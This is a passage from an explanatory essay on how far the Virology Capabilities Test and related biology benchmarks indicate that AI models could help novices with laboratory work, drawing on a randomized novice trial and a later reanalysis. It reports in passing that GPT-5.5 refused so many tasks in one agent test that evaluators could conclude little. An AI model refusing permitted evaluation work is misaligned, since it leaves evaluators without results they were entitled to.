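Götting's claim is narrower. He writes for SecureBio that the test shows AI systems can give troubleshooting advice that normally takes years of training, and that it does not measure hazardousness as such. His claim is about the quality of the advice, and he left it to later laboratory studies to find out whether the advice improves experiments. The team asked some participants whether a model that performed as well as they did on VCT-like problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using language models at work, so their answers were predictions.

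### Why low scores are easier to interpret

Ho and Berg think that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". This difference makes sense if knowledge is only one of several things a person needs. A model that can't diagnose a clearly described failure will probably do no better with a beginner's muddled description, and even one that can may be of little use to that beginner.

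They made a partial exception for the VCT. Because it is difficult and tests tacit knowledge, they thought that a model beating its expert baseline lent special credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs. They still didn't think the evaluations available in mid-2025 provided strong evidence that models could do this, but they couldn't rule it out. They largely supported Anthropic's decision to turn on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

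If Ho and Berg are right, the VCT was most informative about risk while models were doing badly on it, and they had stopped doing badly before it was released. Luca Righetti makes a similar point about biology benchmarks in general in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies could once cite below-expert scores as a reason to think a model was safe. Now that models beat experts on most of these benchmarks, he thinks benchmarks alone are not enough to assess risk.

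### Describing the problem

The virologist who writes a VCT question chooses which facts to include and which picture to show. Someone with a failed experiment has to make those choices, and a beginner may not know that a detail matters. Götting partly accepts the objection that only a trained person could ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can bring a newcomer to the point where they would get stuck without an expert. He thinks the VCT covers the problems that come up at that point. His reply is plausible, but it depends on models being good at teaching beginners, which the VCT doesn't test.

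There is some evidence that a model's success depends heavily on how the problem is described. In *LabBench* (a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had when it had to make a decision, without pointing out what was important, and asked for the next step. The best of the five agents, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A VCT scenario may contain several such hints because its writer knew the answer, but a novice describing a problem usually can't supply them.

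LabBench has only 20 tasks, from drug discovery and genomics, and its criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. OpenAI notes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that everyday work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built around figures from scientific papers may miss. This criticism applies less to the VCT because its pictures are original, but someone still chose each picture to go with a question.

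### Recognizing bad advice

In April 2025, o3 beat most experts on the VCT but still got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of its wrong answers were probably close to correct, and an experienced virologist might spot the faulty part of an answer and use the rest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that a novice may not be able to do this.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows a loss of this kind even without laboratory work. Across its biology tests, novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who couldn't. But they were less accurate than the models working alone, so they missed some correct answers that the models could give.

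### Work done by hand

The VCT involves no physical laboratory work. For people who think manual skill is the main difficulty in such work, this is reason enough to discount the scores. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, holds that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and that no amount of reading replaces it.

Ho and Berg agree that written tests don't measure manual skill, but they think this objection is somewhat overstated. They say expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles. They also point out that not all tacit knowledge is physical, so anyone who sees tacit knowledge in general as a barrier should be at least somewhat more worried when models do well on the part that can be written down. They acknowledge that this is only a partial reply and think a full one would require trials in real laboratories. They leave a second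 objection open, that the work requires expensive facilities that are hard to acquire unnoticed.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) classify laboratory know-how by how long it takes to acquire in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no document covers. If they are right, the VCT tests the know-how that takes years to acquire, and its omission of manual technique matters less than critics suppose. However, they base their estimates mainly on their own laboratory experience and on the large number of students and amateurs who pick up the basic skills.

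### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included o3, ran without safety classifiers, and the researchers chose them partly for their VCT scores. The trial therefore comes close to testing whether a high VCT score means that a model can help novices succeed in the laboratory.

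The outcome the researchers registered in advance was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI help makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold.

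A ratio of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI:

| Ratio | Successes with AI, out of 100 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end) | about 15 | AI gets in the way |
| 1.00 | 20 | no effect |
| 1.42 (estimate) | about 28 | a modest benefit |
| 2.62 (upper end) | about 52 | success more than doubles |

The trial's data are compatible with both no effect from AI and a substantial benefit, so "not significant" should not be read as "no effect". The statistical model estimates an 85.5 percent probability of at least some benefit. The interval is evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses some confidence that there wasn't a large one.

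A trial of this size could easily have missed a real effect. The team planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Given the success rates it observed, the team calculates that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Forecasters had also expected more participants to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions before the results came out for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. The 17 virologists in the survey were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. This raises a slight doubt about the VCT, because its makers relied on virologists to judge where people get stuck without guidance,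 although 17 people is a small sample.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmark scores and laboratory results might diverge. First, experts write the questions in technical language, while novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Second, participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, whereas more than two-thirds of VCT questions include one. But on the one task where the researchers checked, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

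Righetti, a coauthor of the trial, warns that it measured the models' ability combined with the participants' skill at using them, so it may understate what practiced users could achieve. Ho and Berg had earlier cautioned that a trial that supplies a working laboratory may overstate the help a person would get starting from nothing, and that one lasting a few weeks may understate what a determined person could do with more time.

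### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND challenged some readers' view that the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. They reviewed participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Jon Sanders, one of the VCT's authors, coauthored the reanalysis.

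A reanalysis examined the planning that participants did on a computer before the hands-on part of one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key choice right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 ended up with a workable plan. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41 percent, compared with the 21 percent that the original count implies. However, the 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

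The reanalysis weakens the case that manual skill is the main barrier, but it also gives reason not to infer too much from a VCT score. Models that had outscored most virologists on the test still misled novices. The planning involved general methods of the kind the VCT leaves out, so the score was not direct evidence about it.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit, which is reasonable, although better advice would remove only one of the obstacles.

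### One test among several

SecureBio now uses the VCT as one of a larger set of tests. Cai says each test is meant to measure one specific capability, so that SecureBio can combine the tests that matter for a given threat and choose a different combination if the threat changes. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it used four question-and-answer tests including the VCT, two sets of tests in which the model acts as an agent, and a test of whether the model refuses the right requests. Three scientists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model.

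An agent is a model that works through many steps with software tools instead of answering once. Tests like *ABC-Bench* check whether it can complete a complex task from start to finish, which a single written exchange can't show. They also bear on a different risk, that an agent could do the computer work itself for a user who couldn't follow its advice. These tests don't measure how much a novice benefits, and they leave out most of the physical work.

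The VCT is still useful alongside agent tests, partly because failures on agent tests are hard to interpret. *Same Biology, Different Scores* notes that a model may fail an agent task because it lacks the biological knowledge or because it can't get its code to run. SecureBio saw something like this with GPT-5.5, which reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple formatting errors in its programs. GPT-5.5 also refused so many of the tasks in one agent test that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest, though it answered every VCT question.

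The VCT is also much quicker to run than a laboratory trial. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million to build. He proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each new model, and that researchers run trials about twice a year to check how far to trust the benchmark results.
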